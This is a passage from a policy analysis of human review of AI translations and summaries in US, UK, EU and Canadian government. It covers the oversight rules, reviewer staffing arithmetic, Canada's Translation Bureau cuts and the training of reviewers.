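President Trump replaced these rules on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directs agencies to adopt AI faster. It still requires AI to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not require anyone to review an AI translation or assessment.

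*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect rights in practice. This is a fair criticism of the text, but it may not apply to the rules that follow from it. The White House gave officials 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems. It told them to keep the policy as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate, which also confirms that M-25-21 was still in force in June. If officials followed that instruction closely, intelligence agencies could end up with practices similar to the civilian ones. The new policy does not seem to be public. NSPM-11 also orders a classified annex, so agencies may already be working under rules that outsiders can't read.

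The most relevant public rule for intelligence staff is ODNI's directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, signed in January 2025. Under it, staff "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that use AI, and must "be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate. This lets analysts reject a machine translation but does not require them to check one. An analyst who accepted every translation without checking it might violate the tradecraft standards, but would not obviously violate this provision.

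ODNI also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced intelligence data, for instance with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Agencies must audit their AI periodically and keep a register of their models. They can waive the minimum risk practices, but must normally report a waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. Civilian agencies have 30 days to report a waiver but, unlike intelligence agencies, must also publish a summary.

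ICD 505 is probably still in force. A Federation of American Scientists list of directives, archived in July 2026, marks other documents as rescinded but not this one. But ICD 505 takes its minimum risk practices from NSM-25 and the framework, which are no longer in force. Its sentence on rejecting AI findings does not depend on them, but its requirement for impact assessments "consistent with" NSM-25 now refers to a rescinded document. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was already drafting a new policy framework, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies once the new guidance is out.

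### The United Kingdom

Under the UK's AI Playbook, departments should have "meaningful human control" at the right stages of using AI. The Playbook is guidance, so it sets no penalty for departments that ignore it. It doesn't set a qualification for reviewers, such as knowledge of the source language, and largely leaves departments to decide what counts as meaningful.

Data protection law, which the ICO enforces, is binding but applies more narrowly. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone with no meaningful human involvement, the law gives that person extra protection, including the right to ask for a person to intervene and to contest the result. Because Home Office caseworkers decide asylum claims themselves, the department can argue that this protection does not apply to its summary and search tools. That argument depends on caseworkers doing more than approving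 a conclusion the AI has effectively reached for them.

In March 2026 the Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned, which found that the use of these tools may be unlawful. The opinion is a lawyer's view of the law and does not bind the Home Office or the courts. The government says that caseworkers make every decision and must read all the evidence.

British public law has long required decision-makers to consider the relevant evidence and to give the person affected a fair chance to answer the case against them. In this dispute, the government has a good answer on the first requirement if caseworkers read the whole transcript. Its position on the second seems weaker, because claimants don't see the summaries. If a summary left out a woman's second detention and the caseworker refused her claim partly because she had "mentioned only one", she would have a strong complaint,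 but she would first have to find out that the summary existed.

A judge could therefore find one decision unlawful without banning the tools. The result would depend on the records of that case, so the department has good reason to keep each summary and to log when caseworkers opened the transcript.

### The European Union and Canada

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the most detailed wording on oversight. Providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which few other rules mention by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" to oversee it, and must keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

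The Act lists AI that helps officials examine asylum claims as high-risk, but it exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and do not profile people. One of the Act's introductory paragraphs gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task. A provider could therefore conclude that its translation tool is not high-risk, as long as it documents why. Article 14 would then not apply to the tool, even if it mistranslated an asylum statement that might decide the case.

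The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as asylum until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Under the original text, older systems in public authorities had until August 2030 to comply, so an asylum office that bought its software early may have years before it has to meet the requirements.

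National authorities enforce these duties. For asylum systems, the data protection regulator usually does this. Each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies. The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private company runs it. If an intelligence service and an asylum office share a system, the Act still covers the asylum office's use, because the system is not used exclusively for those purposes.

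Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make an administrative decision about someone or help an official make it. It exempts national security systems. A department must rate each system's likely impact from I to IV and publish the result. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, while the system can decide alone at levels I and II. The Treasury Board, which sets management policy for the federal government, oversees the directive.

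The Canadian directive governs who makes the decision, so it offers little protection against errors in what that person reads. An officer who bases the final decision on a faulty translation still meets the requirement for a human decision. The separate notice on GCtranslate addresses such errors more directly by requiring a professional translator to review high-impact translations.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who reviews, and with what qualification | Record | Enforcement | Main exemptions |
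| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 | AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | "Suitable" oversight by trained operators | Impact assessment and signed acceptance of risk | Budget office; agencies must stop non-compliant uses | Intelligence agencies, national security systems, pilots, waivers |
| ODNI, ICD 505 | An intelligence agency uses AI | Staff able to challenge and reject findings | Audits, model register, labels on AI-made data | Agency AI officers and ODNI | Most uses of free public tools, purchase tests, waivers |
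| eCFR, health-care rule | Critical text, need for accuracy, or difficult language | Qualified human translator | None specified for the review | Office for Civil Rights | Programmes without federal health funding or management |
| Department of Justice, 2025 memo | No review duty | Nobody specified | None | None | Not applicable |
| UK AI Playbook | High-risk decisions that AI influences | A person with meaningful control | No set log of reviews | None, as it is guidance | Not binding on anyone |
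| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | People with competence, training and authority | Logs for at least six months | National authorities | Exclusive national security use, some preparatory tasks |
| Canada's directive | Automated systems for administrative decisions | A person decides at levels III and IV | Published impact assessment | Treasury Board | National security systems |

### One statement in two files

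Suppose the Spanish-speaking witness from the police example later applies for asylum in the United States. Her file includes her police statement in the AI translation that dropped the "not", so it reads as though she saw Marcos leave the warehouse. At her interview, she tells the officer that she never saw him leave, and the officer begins to doubt her honesty.

The duty to review depends on where the statement came from. If she submitted it herself, US immigration regulations require a full English translation and the translator's signed certification that the translation is accurate and that they are competent in the language. She could use AI for the draft, but a competent person would have to certify it. A careful translator would restore the missing "not", but since this is a form of sign-off, a careless one might sign without comparing the texts.

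If the government obtained the statement from the foreign police and translated it with AI, M-25-21 applies instead. The translation directly informs the decision, so the agency should presume that its tool is high-impact. The agency must have tested the tool, trained the officer and provided suitable oversight. The applicant should also have access to a human review of the decision. But nobody who reads Spanish has to check the statement before the interview. The asylum seeker, who may have to pay for a translator, therefore has a stricter duty than the government.

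The other systems also leave a gap. A British caseworker has to read all the evidence but may be able to read only the English. In the EU, the translation tool may count as doing a preparatory task, so Article 14 might not apply. In Canada, a person may have to decide the claim, but the GCtranslate notice doesn't include witness statements in its examples of high-impact translations, though a cautious manager would still send one to a professional translator.

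A few months later, an intelligence analyst writing about Marcos's group finds the English text in the asylum file and cites it. The practices in M-25-21 no longer apply at this point. ICD 505 allows the analyst to reject the translation, and the tradecraft standards require a description of the source's credibility, but neither specifically requires the analyst to find a Spanish speaker.

The label may also disappear at this point. ODNI's notice requirement applies to data that "IC AI" (intelligence community AI) produced or substantially influenced. The immigration agency's tool made this translation, so the requirement may not cover it. The analyst could see an ordinary English document in a government file and reasonably assume that a human translator wrote it. Under similar exemptions in the EU and Canada, those rules would not apply to the intelligence service's own systems. Britain's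 intelligence services handle personal data under a separate part of the law, with broad exemptions for national security.

The chance of a correction also falls. In the asylum case, the woman can object when the officer quotes the sentence to her, and she can appeal, but she will probably never know that the intelligence report exists. Even if the officer corrects the asylum file, M-25-21 does not require the agency to send the correction to everyone who received the earlier text, so the false sentence can remain in the intelligence report.

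The error can even resurface if the government later runs a security check on her and finds a human analyst's report stating that she saw Marcos leave. The report looks like independent support for the original translation, but it only repeats the same error. No rule about AI would obviously flag the report, because its most recent author was a person.

A note that stayed with the translation, reading "AI draft, not checked against the Spanish", would prevent this, because the analyst would know to ask a linguist about a sentence that mattered. Checking three sentences would take less than five minutes.

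### Do these rules legitimise weak checks?

Some critics think that policies requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, but that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. The presence of a reviewer reassures the public and gives the agency someone to blame. Green would instead require agencies, before deploying an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

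The objection is particularly serious when a rule applies only to decisions made without a person, because an agency can avoid the rule by having an official approve each result. Requiring "meaningful" involvement is supposed to prevent this, but a court may have to rely on the agency's own description of what the official did. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole somewhat in a 2023 case about credit scores, when it ruled that producing a score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

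The objection applies less to M-25-21 because an agency that adds a reviewer must still test the AI, monitor it and stop using it if it does not comply. But the requirement for "suitable" oversight is vague enough to allow a check that finds almost nothing, and an agency could use its completed paperwork to defend such a check.

Defenders of these rules can reply that agencies would still use AI if the rules were removed. The Justice Department memo encourages AI translation with no required check, and an agency that followed it could easily publish a wrong deadline that any Spanish-speaking official would have noticed. Even a weak duty to review also lets auditors and journalists ask whether the review took place. Canadian translators can complain about the release of unreviewed AI translations partly because the government has promised review for the important ones.

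This reply is a convincing reason to keep the rules, but not to leave their wording unchanged. The health-care rule states in one sentence what qualification a reviewer needs. With a little more text, a rule could also require the reviewer to compare the translation with the source and record any changes. An annual test with planted errors would then show whether the check works, and the rule could require the agency to publish the share of errors that reviewers caught.

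A stricter rule that forbids unreviewed translation could leave a patient with nothing in writing if the clinic has no qualified translator for a rare language. A telephone interpreter could explain the most important points in the meantime. For less urgent text, the rule could allow an unreviewed translation if the clinic labels it clearly, gives the reader a way to ask questions and records why it had no reviewer. The clinic could then use those records to see which languages it most often needs translators for.

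## Who does the reviewing: staffing, training and workload

A clinic can follow the health-care rule only if it has a qualified translator with time to read the text. Other promises of human review also depend on qualified reviewers with enough time. Someone has to decide who the reviewers are, how many the agency needs, and who will replace them when they leave.

### Where agencies put their reviewers

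Some governments keep most of their specialists in one central office. Canada's Translation Bureau had 1,172 employees in March 2026, 683 of them translators, according to its *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. A central office can set a common standard, give each text to someone who knows the subject, and have a second translator revise the first one's work. This makes it good at catching errors of language and terminology. But its translators work apart from the writers, so they know less about what a text was meant to say, and departments have to wait their turn.

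The Bureau also assigns some translators to a single client, sometimes in the client's own building. A specialist who works beside an operational team picks up its background knowledge and is well placed to catch an error like the Israeli army's "payment" for "grip". But this arrangement is less flexible. If ten teams have one translator each, one team may get twenty urgent texts on a day when another gets two, whereas a central office would share them out. The translator may also have no colleague to check the work, and may be under pressure from a manager nearby to finish it.

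Having officials check their own AI translations costs the least, at least on paper, but they often know only one of the two languages well enough to do it. English speakers who translate their own writing into French know what they meant but may be unable to judge the French. When they translate a French email into English, they can judge the English but can't compare it with the original. Both situations seem common, since about 70% of GCtranslate's output is from English into French and 30% is from French into English.

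One example comes from a Bureau presentation that The Logic obtained. A sign, apparently at a security checkpoint, told English speakers to put their keys and phones "in a bin" but told French speakers to put them in the garbage ("dans une poubelle"). An English-speaking official who looked up "poubelle" would find "bin" and feel reassured. The "Bin" example in the GCtranslate training slides probably refers to this sign rather than to a person's name. An official with doubts can use a service, also advertised in the Government of Canada's slides, through which translators give opinions and language advice or revise the text.

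In a tiered system, only risky texts go to a specialist. Jean-François Lymburner, as head of the Translation Bureau, described a future to MultiLingual in which services would range from "minimal and ultra-fast" to one or more rounds of review for complex documents. He said the fast service would not compromise quality, which is hard to believe unless the texts are very simple. The specialist can catch errors only in texts that someone has recognised as risky, so the official who sorts them matters as much as the translator.

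An agency can also have specialists audit a sample after release to estimate how many errors are in the texts that no specialist saw.

### The capacity sum

A short calculation shows how many reviewers an office needs:

reviewers needed = items per day × share reviewed × minutes per item ÷ working minutes per reviewer

Suppose a translation office receives 120 AI-drafted texts a day, each about 400 words long, and translators review all of them. Each review takes 30 minutes, about twice as long as the Finnish translators' speed implies, to leave time for looking things up and asking questions. After meetings and breaks, each reviewer has 360 minutes a day for this work. The office needs 120 × 1 × 30 ÷ 360 = 10 reviewers.

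Now the number of texts grows tenfold, to 1,200, and the office still has ten reviewers. Turning the formula round gives the share they can review:

share reviewed = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ (items per day × minutes per item)

This comes to 10 × 360 ÷ (1,200 × 30), or 10%. If a quarter of the reviewers also leave, it drops to 7.5%.

When the number of drafts grows but review capacity doesn't, released errors increase faster than the volume. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the drafts they read. An office that receives 120 drafts a day and reviews them all gets six faulty drafts and releases an average of 1.8. If the volume rises to 1,200 and the office can still review only 120, it gets 60 faulty drafts. Only six of them reach a reviewer, and about 56 are released, 31 times as many as before.

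If the manager told the ten reviewers to look at everything anyway, each text would get three minutes. The reviewer would have to read 400 words in each language in that time, or about 270 words a minute, which is a little faster than most people read for pleasure and leaves no time to correct anything.

The table shows how much staff time other arrangements would take in this office. It assumes that an official needs half a minute to decide whether a text is risky and five minutes to check a draft.

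| Arrangement for 1,200 texts a day | Texts a specialist reads | Specialists needed | Officials' time per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists review everything | 1,200 | 100 | None |
| Specialists review the riskiest 8% | 96 | 8 | 10 hours |
| Specialists audit a 2% sample | 24 | 2 | None |
| Officials check their own drafts | 0 | 0 | 100 hours |

Self-checking takes 100 hours a day, the equivalent of about 17 full-time officials. Nobody notices this workload because it is spread over hundreds of people, each of whom can skip the checks.

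The office's ten reviewers could cover the riskiest 8% of texts and also audit a sample of the rest, which is probably the best use of them. But risky texts tend to be longer and harder. If they took an hour each to review, the office would need 16 reviewers for them alone. And if officials wrongly labelled a fifth of the risky texts as routine, about 19 a day would go out without a specialist's review.

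The formula also uses averages, but work arrives unevenly. An office with exactly enough staff for an average day will fall behind on a busy one, and either texts will wait or reviews will get shorter. In an extreme case reported in Slator's *Canada's Translation Bureau proposes using AI to address backlog*, Lymburner told a parliamentary committee that translating one set of documents "would take several years". The Bureau had about 100 translators for parliamentary work and already outsourced about half of that work.

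### Testing a claim of full review

The sum is useful for checking official claims. Semah (2026) reported in *Traduction : défendre l'expertise humaine face aux progrès technologiques* that, according to Canada's latest federal budget, a person revises every GCtranslate text before anyone uses it. The sum can help check whether professional translators could have done all of this revision.

GCtranslate produced about 380 million words between its launch in June 2025 and the end of June 2026. At the Finnish post-editing speed of about 1,650 words an hour, reviewing them all would take about 230,000 hours. If each translator reviewed for six hours a day, 225 days a year, the work would occupy about 170 translators, a quarter of the Bureau's total, full-time for a year.

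The true figure is probably higher, because the Finnish speed counts only the time translators spent on each segment and leaves out most of the research and discussion around it. The Bureau's professionals translated 253 million words in the last fiscal year, or about 370,000 for each of its 683 translators. At that pace, the review would take more than 1,000 years of work. That estimate is too high, because checking a good draft is faster than translating and the 683 include inactive staff and managers who don't translate.

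Either way, the Bureau could hardly have found enough reviewers while also doing its normal work. The budget's statement can therefore be true only if it counts officials' checks of their own drafts as review. Even then, it describes what officials should do, which may not be what they actually do, since the government's policy notice only recommends review for routine translations.

The gap is much wider at the European Commission. Its translation department produced about 2.5 million pages in 2025, according to the Commission's *Key figures for 2025*, while its eTranslation system delivered 890 million, up from 19 million in 2017. Even if the department dropped all its other work and reviewed machine pages ten times as fast as it translates, it would cover less than 3% of them. The Commission describes these pages as "raw machine translations", which is more honest than promising a review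 that nobody has time to do. Many eTranslation users are not Commission staff.

### The bodies above the reviewers

Chief AI officers and inspectors rarely read individual outputs, but they can find out whether anyone else does. A chief AI officer in a US civilian agency can refuse a waiver or pilot that lacks a realistic plan for reviewers. That officer usually also has to promote AI within the agency, which is a reason to want a more independent check.

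Inspectors general provide one form of oversight. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* lists audits, evaluations, inspections and investigations among the office's tasks, which cover more than $80.8 billion in spending. Inspectors have to fit AI reviews around the rest of this work, so they may look at a translation tool once in several years, if at all. In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat monitors how departments adopt GCtranslate, and the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada must reassess its notice within two years.

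An inspector with little time could start with how many outputs the agency says it reviewed, how many reviewers it had, and how many hours they worked. In the invented office, the inspector would find within minutes that each text counted as reviewed had received three minutes at most. The inspector would then know where to look for remaining errors, though finding out how many there were would take longer.

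### Cuts at Canada's Translation Bureau

The Translation Bureau plans to cut 339 positions between 2025 and 2030, which the Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), the translators' union, puts at nearly a quarter of the workforce. In *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), CAPE objects that the remaining translators will have to work faster with fewer resources, and that quality will suffer. The union told Morrison that French speakers will bear the loss in a "two-tier system", because more than 90% of federal translation is from English into French. Rebei (2026) reported in *« Le français en paye le prix »* that two other unions and several opposition MPs had joined the protest by October 2026.

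Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, took a more moderate position than the union. Burke accepts that AI can help with translation when the government deploys it properly, but says a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors. Burke has also promised to monitor the situation closely.

The government responds that demand has dropped. The Bureau's business plan says departments are turning to free internet tools or buying their own AI, and that the job cuts are necessary for the Bureau's finances. Mario Morneau, a spokesperson for its parent department, said the losses would include administrative and management jobs, the final number could vary, and the Bureau would adjust its plans if demand rose. The Bureau will also keep using private translation companies.

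The first year's figures, from the 2025–2026 data and the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025*, allow a partial test of both positions.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words translated by professionals | 325 million | 253 million | −22% |
| Translators | 730 | 683 | −6% |
| Administrative and other staff | 435 | 383 | −12% |
| Student translators | 69 | 36 | −48% |
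| Revenue of the Bureau's revolving fund | $166.7 million | $141.6 million | −15% |

The government is right that demand is falling. The Bureau translated 371 million words in 2023–24, according to the Government of Canada's *The Translation Bureau*, so the total has fallen by almost a third in two years. An election slowed Parliament's work in 2025, but the number of words translated for departments also fell by a fifth. Antoine Hersberger of CAPE claimed in 2025 that clients who switch to AI usually return within months after finding serious mistakes, but any such returns have not stopped the decline.

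The published totals can't settle the union's claim about workload because they don't separate in-house translators from freelancers. Words fell much faster than the number of translators, which seems to contradict the union, but Hersberger's explanation in The Logic was that the Bureau was sending less work to freelancers. If freelancers did 40% of the words in the first year and 20% in the second, for example, the in-house average would have risen 11%, from about 267,000 words per translator to 296,000, even as the total dropped. Officials can also ask the Bureau to review their AI drafts, and it's unclear whether the totals include those words.

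A more basic problem with Morneau's promise to follow demand is that officials who wrongly believe an AI draft is fine don't ask for a translator, so demand could fall while the need for review rises. The Bureau's finances make this worse. Its revolving fund went from a surplus of $3.6 million to a deficit of $4.7 million in one year. The fund presumably depends mostly on fees from departments, so every text that moves from a paid translator to GCtranslate reduces the income that pays for people who could check it. A fixed budget for reviewing a sample of GCtranslate's output would avoid this, because it wouldn't depend on officials' requests.

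The number of officials who check their own drafts is also falling. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government will spend $1 billion on adopting AI while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. If the amount of work stays the same, each remaining official will have about 11% more to do.

### "Untenable"

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, according to Will, citing cuts to staff and contract support. Rojas said AI tools would have to do the work and then report back.

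Rojas was talking about IT and AI agents, not translation. In Rojas's view, agents should have minimal privileges and operate without a person only where the agency has analysed its networks, isolated the risky parts and set up continuous monitoring. These are sensible ways to limit the damage from software that might delete files or open a connection it shouldn't. In a translation or an intelligence summary, however, the damage comes from errors in meaning, such as a missing "not", which network monitoring would not detect.

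Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event, though Will doesn't quote him replying directly to Rojas. Phogat favours keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, because the person who does it remains responsible for what happens. His argument about responsibility is good, but agencies would still need staff to do the reviewing. If an agency accepts his argument without hiring anyone, its staff will probably end up approving outputs without properly reviewing them.

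The two positions are closer than they seem once an agency calculates how much output its staff can review. If they can review only 10%, Rojas is right that people can't check everything, and Phogat's concern becomes a question of which 10% to check. For some uses, the agency won't be able to review enough of the output to use the AI safely, and should produce less of it.

### Military linguists

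Intelligence work has long been short of people with foreign-language skills. Rahimi notes that recent figures are hard to find, but reports that in 2016 fewer than 500 people across Britain's armed forces had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. In the United States, at least 80% of special operations forces are supposed to have a minimum level of proficiency, but only three of the Army's eight active-duty formations met that target in 2023.

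These figures measure different things. A soldier with the minimum level may be able to hold a simple conversation, but checking a translated phone call takes far more skill. A planning document from the Defense Language Institute, the US military's language school, lists technical vocabulary, in-depth knowledge of the target and tradecraft skills among the requirements for language professionals. Even meeting the 80% target in full would show little about how many people could catch the mistranslated name of a weapon part.

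The State Department had a similar problem. In September 2016, officers who didn't meet the language requirement held 23% of its overseas posts that had one, according to the GAO. The share was 37% in the Near East. The overall share had fallen by eight percentage points since 2008, so such gaps can shrink slowly.

More recent evidence concerns the capacity to train linguists rather than their number. The Defense Language Institute had fewer instructors and a smaller budget in the 2025–26 fiscal year, according to Monterey County Now's *Force Reduction*. In Divergent Options' *An Assessment of Human-Technological Teaming Solutions for Intelligence Collection Purposes* (2026), one US Army officer argues, from experience running small intelligence teams in Africa, that a lack of linguists still hinders operations there.

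The number of machine translations that need checking is likely to grow. The Pentagon has hired the company LILT to supply AI translation to forces worldwide, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use*. The military can buy more of this software within months, but linguists take much longer to train. Students on the Defense Language Institute's traditional courses have six or seven hours of classes a day and two or three hours of homework, according to the institute's *Air Force hosts Cryptologic Language Analyst Convention* (2026). A newer course, Linguist Next, began in 2023 but is open only to some students of Arabic.

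### Learning to review when AI does the first draft

Junior translators traditionally start with simple texts, which a senior colleague corrects. They learn from the corrections which mistakes are easy to make. AI now drafts many of those texts, so an office can save money by hiring fewer juniors. The office may not notice any harm from this for years.

Suppose an office has 20 senior reviewers, two retire each year, and a junior needs six years of practice to replace one. If the office stops hiring juniors today, those already in training will fill every vacancy for six years. After that, the number of reviewers falls by two a year. If the office starts hiring again as soon as the decline begins, the new juniors will be ready six years later, when only eight reviewers remain.

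The Translation Bureau's falling student numbers are an early sign of this. They dropped from 69 to 36 in one year, much faster than the number of translators. One year's figures don't establish a trend, and the budget may explain the drop better than AI does, but fewer students in 2025 means fewer people who could become experienced revisers in the early 2030s.

Practice at translating isn't enough to prepare someone for revising. Pamela, a Bureau employee who moved from translating to revising, says in the Government of Canada's profile that revising is harder, and that a reviser has to find every error without rewriting the text or introducing new mistakes. These demands correspond to the catch rate and the false-correction rate. A junior could start learning to balance the two in the first year, with a senior colleague marking the results.

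An office could also have juniors translate without AI one day a week. At the Finnish speeds, a translator produces about 13% less on such a day, which reduces the week's output by less than 3%. If better AI doubled a translator's speed, the same day would reduce it by 10%. The loss grows as the AI improves, so an office that wants this practice should probably protect the time in advance.

### What agencies teach

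Most of the training that agencies have described teaches staff to use AI correctly. Gray Barrett, a State Department official who spoke at the same conference as Rojas, said new American diplomats take an "SI module" (for "super intelligence") that covers the rules, the available tools and how not to use them. Barrett said new officers therefore know from the start how to frame their thinking about foreign policy. Pfaff argues that AI can narrow the questions analysts ask, so it would be worrying if the officers learned this framing from the AI.

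Barrett also estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week. If each diplomat spent a quarter of that time opening sources to check claims, they could check about ten claims a week at three minutes each.

A short course might not make people better reviewers. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people who knew a little about AI followed its advice most often. The experiment didn't test training, so it can't show that an introductory module causes over-reliance. But the result is a good reason to test how well new diplomats catch planted errors before and after the module, since a module that raised only their confidence would do harm.

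The public knows less about how intelligence analysts learn to check AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes reorganisations at the CIA and the NSA, including an NSA centre for AI that should be fully running in January 2027, but these are changes to structure and purchasing. The most detailed proposal for analysts comes from outside the agencies. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) argues that analysts need to be able to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resembled the material in front of them, and what its output represents, but don't need to know how to build AI tools.

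Ellison also separates tasks that an analyst could have done by hand from results that an analyst might never have reached alone. This distinction helps in planning training. A linguist can check a machine transcript by listening to the recording, provided the agency still has people who understand the dialect. If software reports a hidden pattern in ten million phone records, nobody can redo the work by hand, so the analyst has to test the software in other ways, such as running it on records where the pattern should not exist. Reviewers therefore need both older skills, such as knowing a dialect, and new testing skills, and an agency that teaches only AI literacy will be poorly prepared for much of its review work.

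### Are reviewers losing their skills?

Much of this debate rests on argument. Jamie McLennan, president of Manitoba's association of translators and interpreters, told Semah that translators already spend their time cleaning up after AI, and asked whether the profession should become correction work. McLennan doesn't reject AI altogether. The complaint is a credible description of the job, but it doesn't show that translators have become worse at finding errors.

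Ellison similarly expects analysts to struggle to keep their critical skills while using AI, and suggests that people who grew up with digital technology may trust it too easily. The essay contains no original measurements, and Ellison acknowledges that even an optimistic 2019 report described the effects on analysts' thinking as uncertain.

Reviewers could also plausibly improve, because they see many more texts than a translator who works from scratch, AI can explain unfamiliar terms instantly, and an office can generate as many practice texts with planted errors as it likes. Whether these advantages make up for the lost practice depends on how the office uses them. A reviewer who approves 300 good drafts a day and never hears about the errors they missed gets very little practice at finding errors.

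An agency could measure this at modest cost. Each year, it could give its reviewers the same kind of test, with 50 planted errors and no AI help, and compare people who joined before the AI tools were introduced with people who joined afterwards, at the same stage of their careers. It should start before the earlier group retires, because the comparison needs both groups.
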